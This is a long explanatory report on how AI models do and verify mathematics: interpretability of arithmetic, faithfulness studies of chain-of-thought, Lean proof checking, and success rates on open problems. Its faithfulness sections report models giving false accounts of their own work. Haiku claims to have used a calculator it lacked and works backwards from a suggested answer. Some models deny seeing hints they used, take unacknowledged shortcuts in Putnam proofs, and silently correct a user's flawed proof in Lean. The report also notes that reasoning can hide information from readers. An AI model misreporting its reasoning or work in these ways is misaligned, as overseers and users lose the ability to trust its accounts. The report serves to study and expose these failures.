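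Haiku uses the same features when the text contains no explicit sum. It adds 36 to 59 to predict 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### Where these accounts agree and clash

All three studies of general-purpose models describe several partial results that the model combines at the end. Haiku's last-digit features fit the helix well, because a last digit is equivalent to a position on a circle of period 10. They also fit the bag of heuristics, because "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is the kind of rule that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

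Researchers disagree about whether a single procedure produces the partial results. Nikankin and colleagues argue that none does, and that periodic patterns are only part of the explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models build the answer's helix by rotation. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. Part of it is probably about the level of description. A neuron that reads the circle of period 2 will respond to even numbers, so one group can describe it as part of a trigonometric calculation and the other as a rule about even numbers.

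Until someone shows how GPT-J turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, we can't rule out that it uses a large collection of rules. GPT-J also gets almost one in five of these small sums wrong. That error rate is easier to explain if the model combines many imprecise clues, though noise could also cause errors in an exact method.

### Why this doesn't extend to research proofs

The answers in these experiments are usually a single token, while a proof of a few pages may have 5,000. Lindsey and colleagues report that the overall picture for one trace usually becomes clear within one to two hours. At that rate, tracing every token of the proof would take one person two and a half to five years of full-time work, not counting the reasoning before the proof. Many tokens, such as the third word of a stock phrase, would be uninteresting. But the method gave satisfying insight on only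 about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even those traces captured a small fraction of the mechanism.

The method also can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another, because it takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. In a proof, choosing which earlier lemma to use is often the interesting decision, and that choice presumably depends heavily on attention.

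Work from 2026 hasn't closed this gap. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still studies sums such as 143 + 81. It finds that models that are good at arithmetic divide the work between different parts of the network, while weak ones don't, and it notes that reasoning-heavy tasks are less well understood. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle arithmetic in symbols, words and code. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) looks beyond arithmetic and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Knowing which approach a model is taking would be useful, but it wouldn't explain how the model found a particular lemma.

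### What models leave out of their reasoning

Asking the model how it got an answer is much easier than tracing features, but the reply may be wrong. After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced this longer conversation, they found the same rough-sum and last-digit features as before. Haiku had evidently learned to explain addition from human explanations and learned to do addition separately.

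This example covers only explanations given after the answer, as Haiku's was. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, that text can affect the result. Such reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a prompt that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. Their hints also included patterns in the worked examples, such as always putting the right answer first. These patterns changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't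 mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign that an explanation is complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some models denied seeing a hint they had used.

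Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rates are fairly rough, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

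The questions in these tests came from general knowledge and science exams, where a model can adopt a hint without doing any work. A hint about a proof is less useful, because the model still has to write an argument. But a user who mentions the expected value of a constant is giving the same kind of hint as in the exams. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. The researchers traced its computation and found that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and then presenting 0.8 as the value of the cosine. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755.) When they changed the suggested answer, the calculation Haiku presented changed to match.

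When given no suggested answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it computing the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result. So the same model's written reasoning can be faithful on one problem and invented on another, and the difference isn't obvious from the text.

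### Unacknowledged shortcuts on Putnam problems

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in mathematics without planting anything in the prompts. They gave six models 215 Putnam competition problems whose answers are hard to guess, and kept only the solutions with correct final answers. A model then searched these solutions for steps that were essential to the argument, clearly illogical and never acknowledged as such. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

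One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 1, one solution is a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3. For n = 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14, and 14 isn't four times a square. It then cited a "careful examination of the constraints", which its solution didn't contain, and concluded that no solutions exist for any n from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. The conclusion is correct, and a few lines about divisibility by 2 and 3 would prove it.

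| Model | Correct answers out of 215 | Share with an unacknowledged shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 114 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 1.2% |

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more faithful. Their evidence is good for Claude but weak for DeepSeek, where the percentages correspond to three solutions and two. They report the same pattern for two Qwen models from Alibaba, with 8.7% for the ordinary model and 2.4% for the reasoning model. But those percentages match 10 of 115 and 1 of 41 correct answers, and the paper lists 115 correct answers for the reasoning model. The two rates may therefore be swapped, which would mean the reasoning model took more shortcuts.

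When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% again contained one, so the shortcuts weren't random slips. Presumably the model can often guess the answer to such a problem but can't prove it. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using written reasoning to discount bad answers but not to certify good ones. This is sensible because even reasoning with no visible gaps may conceal a guess.

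### When the written steps do the work

In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, responded to the hint experiments by arguing that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in the sense of leaving out a hint the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way, because a transformer can only do a limited amount of computation before it writes anything. On a hard problem, the model therefore has to do much of the computation in the written steps, and a reader who follows them sees much of what it did.

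Experiments can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If it does, the answer should change. Young describes such experiments on Claude models by Lanham and colleagues, who found that the dependence varied substantially between tasks. This fits the reply, but it also means a reader can't assume the written steps matter on any particular problem.

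Even necessary steps may be incomplete or unreadable. A model can do the hard part of a step internally and write only the result. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the written steps may include less of the computation than they did in 2025.

Users often can't read all of a model's reasoning because companies release only a summary. Young's results give some idea of what a summary might leave out. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' full reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A summary may keep more than a final answer does, but whoever decides what goes into it also decides which shortcuts and abandoned attempts users can see.

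### Explaining a model and checking its proof

A reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Subtracting 59 from 95 is enough to check that 36 + 59 = 95. The reader doesn't need to know about rough sums and last digits, and Haiku's false explanation about carrying doesn't make the answer wrong. Checking a 40-page proof likewise means checking that each step follows from what came before, and a full explanation of the network wouldn't fix a step that doesn't.

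This also makes unfaithful reasoning less harmful. The Putnam solution above is not a proof because it covers only one of infinitely many cases, and a careful reader can see that without deciding whether the reasoning was faithful.

Reading a solution's argument can't verify claims about how the model produced it. If a model writes that it tested a conjecture up to one million, the reader needs the program or a record of the run, since Haiku claimed to have used a calculator when it hadn't. A correct proof also doesn't show whether earlier work deserves credit. First Proof's referees couldn't tell whether two systems had drawn on Dan Turetsky's published work, and the systems' own accounts wouldn't have been reliable evidence.

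Understanding a model's internals better could also help readers decide what to check first. Young mentions studies that probed a model's activations for information, missing from its written reasoning, about whether an answer is correct. If such probes worked on long proofs, a mathematician with 50 candidate proofs could start with the most promising ones, but would still have to read them.

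## Checking by calculation and by proof assistant

A user can fully check some of a model's claims without trusting that model or any other. The table lists four kinds of claim, ordered roughly by how much human time they take to check.

| Claim | How to check it | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit counterexample | Calculate whether it has the required properties | The arithmetic |
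| The result of a long computation | Run the program again, or write a second one | The programs |
| A theorem with a Lean proof | Compile the proof and read the formal statement | Lean's kernel and the reading of the statement |
| A theorem with only a prose proof | Read every step | The reader |

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about polynomial maps from n complex numbers to n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is a polynomial built from its partial derivatives. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map has an inverse nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse on the whole space.

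Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the refutation to July 19, 2026, when Levent Alpöge published a map in three variables, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With x, y and z for the variables, the three coordinates of F(x, y, z) are:

```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
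y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

One of the check's two parts is to compute the determinant of the matrix of derivatives. At a point (0, 0, z), the matrix has rows (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its determinant is −2. A computer algebra system can expand the determinant for general x, y and z, and all the terms cancel except −2.

The other part is to show that F has no inverse, for which it is enough to find different points with the same image. F takes (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first of these is obvious from the formulas. At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the coordinates are

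−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point works the same way. For more than three variables, leaving the extra variables unchanged gives another counterexample, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. F has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and Tao counts 1,329 non-constant coefficients that all have to vanish. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. The calculation doesn't explain why the map works, but mathematicians found a geometric reason within days. According to Gao, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve.

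### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so a short calculation can't settle them. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls how David Hilbert defined a proof that anyone could check mechanically. Such a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement "B" that follows from the earlier entries "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written this way. Lean uses a different logical system, but its finished proofs are just as explicit, and software fills in most of the detail.

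Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), introduces the language with a definition of odd numbers, a theorem, a correct proof and an incorrect one. A similar example takes two lines:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem seven_is_odd : IsOdd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines "n is odd" to mean that some whole number k satisfies n = 2k + 1. In the second, the text between the colon and the `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The proof has two parts, the number 3 and `rfl`, which stands for the rule that anything equals itself. To check the proof, the kernel replaces `IsOdd 7` with its definition, puts 3 in place of k, and computes 2 × 3 + 1. The result is 7, so both sides are the same and the rule applies. With 4 instead of 3, the right side would be 9 and Lean would reject the proof.

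Long proofs work the same way. A person or a model usually writes short commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "rewrite using this lemma", and these generate the complete proof object. The kernel checks only that object. A badly written tactic or a model's mistake can waste time, but neither can make a false step pass unless the kernel has a bug.

### What the check leaves open

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask when someone claims that a proof has been checked in Lean, especially if a model wrote the code. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel?

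Compiling is the most mechanical of these checks, but it can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine soon ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until he had compiled it, which he did on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also put the code in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run programs and could in theory delete the user's files.

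Code can also compile without proving its main theorem. The word `sorry` stands in for any missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean then treats as true, even if the axiom is the theorem itself. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. The tool comparator, described on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, automates this check. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement with a placeholder for its proof, a second file with the claimed proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The tool checks that the second file proves the same statement using only the permitted axioms.

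How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, from one designed to mislead. A model trained to get proofs accepted might produce proofs closer to the second kind without anyone intending it. Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug, which means it could accept an invalid proof. Checking the same proof with several independently written kernels makes such a bug much less likely to go unnoticed.

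Statement fidelity is harder, because no program knows what the author meant. If the definition above had said n = 2k, Lean would have accepted a proof that 6 is odd. Mistakes in real statements are less obvious. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, and writes:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
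  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The arrow in this statement means "if … then", so the statement says only that for every n there is a p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof picks p = 0, which is never greater than n, so the condition never applies and the statement is trivially true. The intended statement is that for every n there is a p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are prime. Replacing the arrow with "and" (∧) expresses this, and the one-line proof then fails.

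A statement that doesn't express the intended theorem can also be false. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This kind of mistake is less dangerous because nobody will be able to prove the statement.

Any Lean expert could catch these errors by reading a few lines. But when the objects involved are missing from Mathlib, Lean's expert-reviewed library of mathematics, defining them may take thousands of lines. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

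He considers a proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally left out a group, the classification would be false and the proof would have failed. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover a definition that lets in too much, since that would make the theorem easier to prove and the mistake could go unnoticed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but expect a rushed effort to do lasting damage.

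### How well models write Lean

*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, June 2026) compared 14 models on two sets of 50 theorems. One set came from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems. The other came from miniCTX, where each theorem depends on definitions and lemmas that the model has to read first, as in research. The models had 32 attempts per theorem, in two formats. In one, the attempts were independent. In the other, each new prompt contained the previous attempt and Lean's error messages.

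When shown error messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 92% of the competition theorems and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% of the research-style ones. Seeing the messages raised Opus's score on the research-style set by 22 points. Gemini 3 Flash lost 24 points there and Qwen 3.5 lost 22, and the average change over all models was slightly negative. Klingner and colleagues suspect that long messages overload the smaller models. A model shown its last failed proof may also keep patching it, while an independent attempt can start with a better idea. Each of the 50 theorems is worth two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

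Models trained specifically for Lean did reasonably well on the competition problems but came last on the research-style set, over 20 points behind the next worst model when attempts were independent. Competition results are evidently a poor guide to how well a prover handles unfamiliar definitions.

Misused tactics, wrong syntax, unfinished proofs and failed generations together made up 54.7% of the errors. In many of its failures, Opus wrote `sorry`, which amounts to abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes kept issuing tactics after the proof was complete. Models also invented plausibly named lemmas that aren't in Mathlib, such as `Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg`. An invented lemma in a prose proof can mislead a referee for hours, as happened with invented citations in First Proof, but in Lean it produces an error message and wastes only one attempt. For the most expensive model in the test, an attempt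 cost about seven cents on average.

These scores were out of date within months. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had been working on his own formalization of a more modern proof since 2024. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the model's proof took eleven days. In November, Taylor published *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), which has instructions for mathematicians who want to verify their own papers with a commercial model.

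Klingner and colleagues attached every proof to the dataset's own formal statement, so a model couldn't succeed by changing the theorem. This was sensible, but it meant the test measured only proving, not translation into formal language. There are fewer figures for translation. About 15% of FaithSieve's audited translations of small proof steps changed the meaning. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

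The two percentages are similar by coincidence, since they measure different things. The FaithSieve figure is the rate of mistranslations. The October figure seems mostly to reflect incomplete code, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. But a reader who assumes that a paper listed "with Lean code" has code covering its main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight. Neither figure measures how often a formal statement meant to match a main theorem fails to do so.

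### When Lean proves the theorem by another route

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which relies on the factorization p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. (At x = 0, that product is −1, but p(0) is 1.) Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore confirmed the theorem, but not the argument the user had asked about.

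A model that translates a written proof into Lean may correct an error in the proof without reporting it. The model usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the statement, so a silent correction is the quickest way to finish.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the derivatives of one function by those of another, with four extra derivatives on the right-hand side. The Lean version has five, so its estimate is weaker. In a later step, about the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Its exponents differ from the paper's, and its bound contains a term that the paper's doesn't.

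None of this casts doubt on the Lean theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof doesn't use the stronger estimate, so the estimate can't be essential to the theorem. But the differences matter to someone who wants to use the paper. As far as anyone has shown, only the prose supports the four-derivative bound in Lemma 8.6, so a mathematician who cites it should check it like any other unrefereed lemma.

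The study also contains a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can always do it. This worst-case result doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary papers. The examples can't show that either, because the researchers picked them by hand, partly with a model's help.

### The audit of OpenAI's August results

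On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. The public code lists no placeholders in any of the ten main proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined what human reviewers had established about the results by late August.

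They distinguish the theorem encoded in Lean from the theorem argued for in the manuscript and the achievement advertised to the public. Lean checks the encoded theorem. Whether it means the same as the manuscript's theorem is a question of statement fidelity. The advertised achievement also involves novelty and credit, which no proof can establish. In the chapter on the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute, the mathematics was very likely correct according to all three reports. Their main reservation was about originality, since some of the tools were already well established.

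The distinction also matters when later work seems to confirm a result. One chapter refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups are determined by the operator algebras built from them. OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. The mathematician Zhou independently found a pair of such groups, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. One pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so the refutation no longer depends on OpenAI's proof, though the existence of the infinite family still does.

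No confirmed substantive error in a main result remains after 18 reports on the ten chapters, but the reports vary widely in depth. One reviewer recalculated a central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, but accepted many of the surrounding estimates without rederiving them. Three chapters had only one report each. One reviewer of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, an inequality about convex bodies, asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that chapter as incompletely verified. If its Lean statement matches the manuscript's theorem, the theorem is still true and the doubt concerns only the written argument.

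The reviewers raised one apparent error, in the chapter on repeated quantum games. A condition in the manuscript involves the probability of failure, written as W with a bar over it. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to involve the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which even has a counterexample, but the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Pasting a paper into a model for checking carries the same risk, so giving the model the LaTeX source is safer.

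Sienicki and Sienicki's audit assessed the reports and did not reconstruct the ten proofs. They also helped to assemble the collection of reports, so they were partly reviewing their own project. The 18 documents may not come from 18 independent reviewers, and the archive doesn't always show how much a reviewer relied on AI. Finding no errors in such reports is moderate evidence for the manuscripts. The Lean proofs are much stronger evidence for the theorems, provided the Lean statements match them.

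### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an extreme case, because at first there was no manuscript to review. On November 20 he released 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note that doesn't contain the argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day by answering Buzzard's four questions:

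1. **Statement.** The theorem is Mathlib's own `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code, and all obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **Match.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement.
4. **Kernel.** Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, as did several checkers written by other people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. All of them ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the source files couldn't have interfered.

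This certification is so strong because people with no stake in the proof had fixed the statement beforehand. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It needed some care because the hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and the function has no value at s = 1. Lean's functions must have a value everywhere, so the software had assigned one there that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, an early version of the statement would have been trivially false. Fukui reports that Loeffler and Stoll showed the value to be about −0.98, and the current statement explicitly excludes s = 1.

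Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested the meaning of the statement in another way. He connected the theorem to equivalent inequalities that don't mention the zeta function's zeros at all. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that for every positive whole number n,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) log Hₙ,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A reader who doubts a formal definition of the zeta function can check the definitions in this inequality much more easily.

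By November 25 the proof had a compact version of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original, and six kernels accepted it. Explaining the proof is slower. A 265-page guide from that week reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true before anyone had written a complete argument that people could read.

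### A proof that failed in Lean

In 2026 Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Such papers nearly always contain a mistake. A reviewer declined to search the roughly 60 pages for it and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with AI coding agents. Fukui had never written Lean but took the advice.

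The argument was an induction on the number of different primes of the form 4m + 1 that divide the entries. Lean verified the cases with up to two such primes, but the step to more than two could not be verified. The manuscript's proof relied on the inference that if certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, their values are never square numbers, which doesn't follow. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

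To continue, Fukui had to state the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, and then saw that the paper didn't prove it. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows if the hypothesis is true, but it didn't locate the mistake or show that the theorem is false. Anyone who wants to finish the proof can now start with that hypothesis.

A prose proof can hide an unjustified premise behind a word like "clearly". In Lean, the author has to prove the premise or leave it visible as a hypothesis, an axiom or a placeholder. This exposed Fukui's gap because neither Fukui nor the agents could fill it. In the polynomial example from Bastounis and colleagues, the model filled the gap in Lean, so it remained only in the prose. An author who wants to check the written argument should therefore ask the model to report every step it changed, and compare the two versions at those steps.

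## Success and error rates on open problems

A Lean proof can show that an announced theorem is true, but not how many problems the model failed to solve. A company that announces ten correct proofs may have tried 20 problems or 20,000. A few projects have published both the number of problems they tried and the number they solved, and their success rates range from about 2% to more than 50%.

### Why announcements don't give a rate

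At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao observed that most evidence of AI solving research problems had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list four shortcomings from the lecture and add a fifth, about comparing models:

1. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
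3. They rarely publish their prompts and interactions, so mathematicians may have steered the model to an unknown degree.
4. Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data.
5. Nobody runs different models on the same problems, so it is unclear which models could have found the result.

OpenAI's August results illustrate the first shortcoming. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten". The software developer Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. It is just as hard for outsiders to judge how much humans helped. In February, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

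Selection also hides how often a model is wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 10 are right, and a company's mathematicians reject 85 of the 90 wrong ones. The company then announces 15 solutions, and two thirds of them are right. Someone who uses the same model without those mathematicians still gets nine wrong solutions out of ten.

### Two runs on hundreds of Erdős problems

Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them, which makes them convenient for large experiments. In a run published in early 2026, Google DeepMind gave Aletheia about 700 problems that the website listed as open. Aletheia's verifier rejected most of the attempts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report that people then reached a clear verdict on 200 of the remaining solutions:

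- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 (25%) were technically correct, but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, often one that made it trivial.
- 13 (6.5%) were correct and answered the intended problem.

The precision is therefore 31.5% if a technically correct answer to the wrong question counts, and 6.5% if it doesn't. The solve rate is about 2%, and the rate of new solutions is lower still, because most of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The website had listed those problems as open because nobody had connected the old papers to them.

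Adamczewski and Bloom describe a second run, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues used a system that searches for Lean proofs. They ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized by then, and it resolved nine (2.5%). Lean would have rejected a wrong proof, but the nine statements belong to seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously resolved. One of the others asks about the density of a set, which has several definitions. The system disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for a second, and the version for a third is still open.

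### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticized the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress because they vary widely in difficulty. Many of the first ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom therefore picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, choosing only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before.

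Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It can use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. In the first round, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems (3%). Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra also solved a third problem in that run, which may be the most interesting one. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model proved that it need not be, because however small the fraction, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this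 solution because the attempt cost $405, which was over the limit. The software had allowed this because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so it used the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsuccessful attempts actually cost about $550 each. With a limit of $550, the score would have been 4%.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and varying set-ups.

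| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (the 1931 question) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 (7%) succeeded, but the success rate varied widely between problems. The model solved two problems on every attempt and never solved 56 others. If its average chance of solving those 56 were 5% per attempt, the probability that all 172 attempts on them would fail would be about 1 in 7,000. With an average chance of 1%, it would be about 18%. So running the same model a few more times probably wouldn't help much on most of these problems, though it sometimes does help, as Problems 548 and 571 show.

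Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of one solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. All the attempts together used over $220,000 of computation and produced five solutions, at about $44,000 each.

The 3% probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because the model had to write every proof in Lean within the budget. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture earlier in the year took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't contain. A model could find an equally good argument but run out of money while formalizing it. The test also gives no credit for showing that a problem is at least as hard as a famous one, which mathematicians would often accept as a final answer.

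By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had fixed the list in August, so nobody could have chosen the problems to make AI look good. The 25% combines everyone's attempts, so it isn't the success rate of any one system, and nobody knows how many attempts there were.

### Two hundred random conjectures

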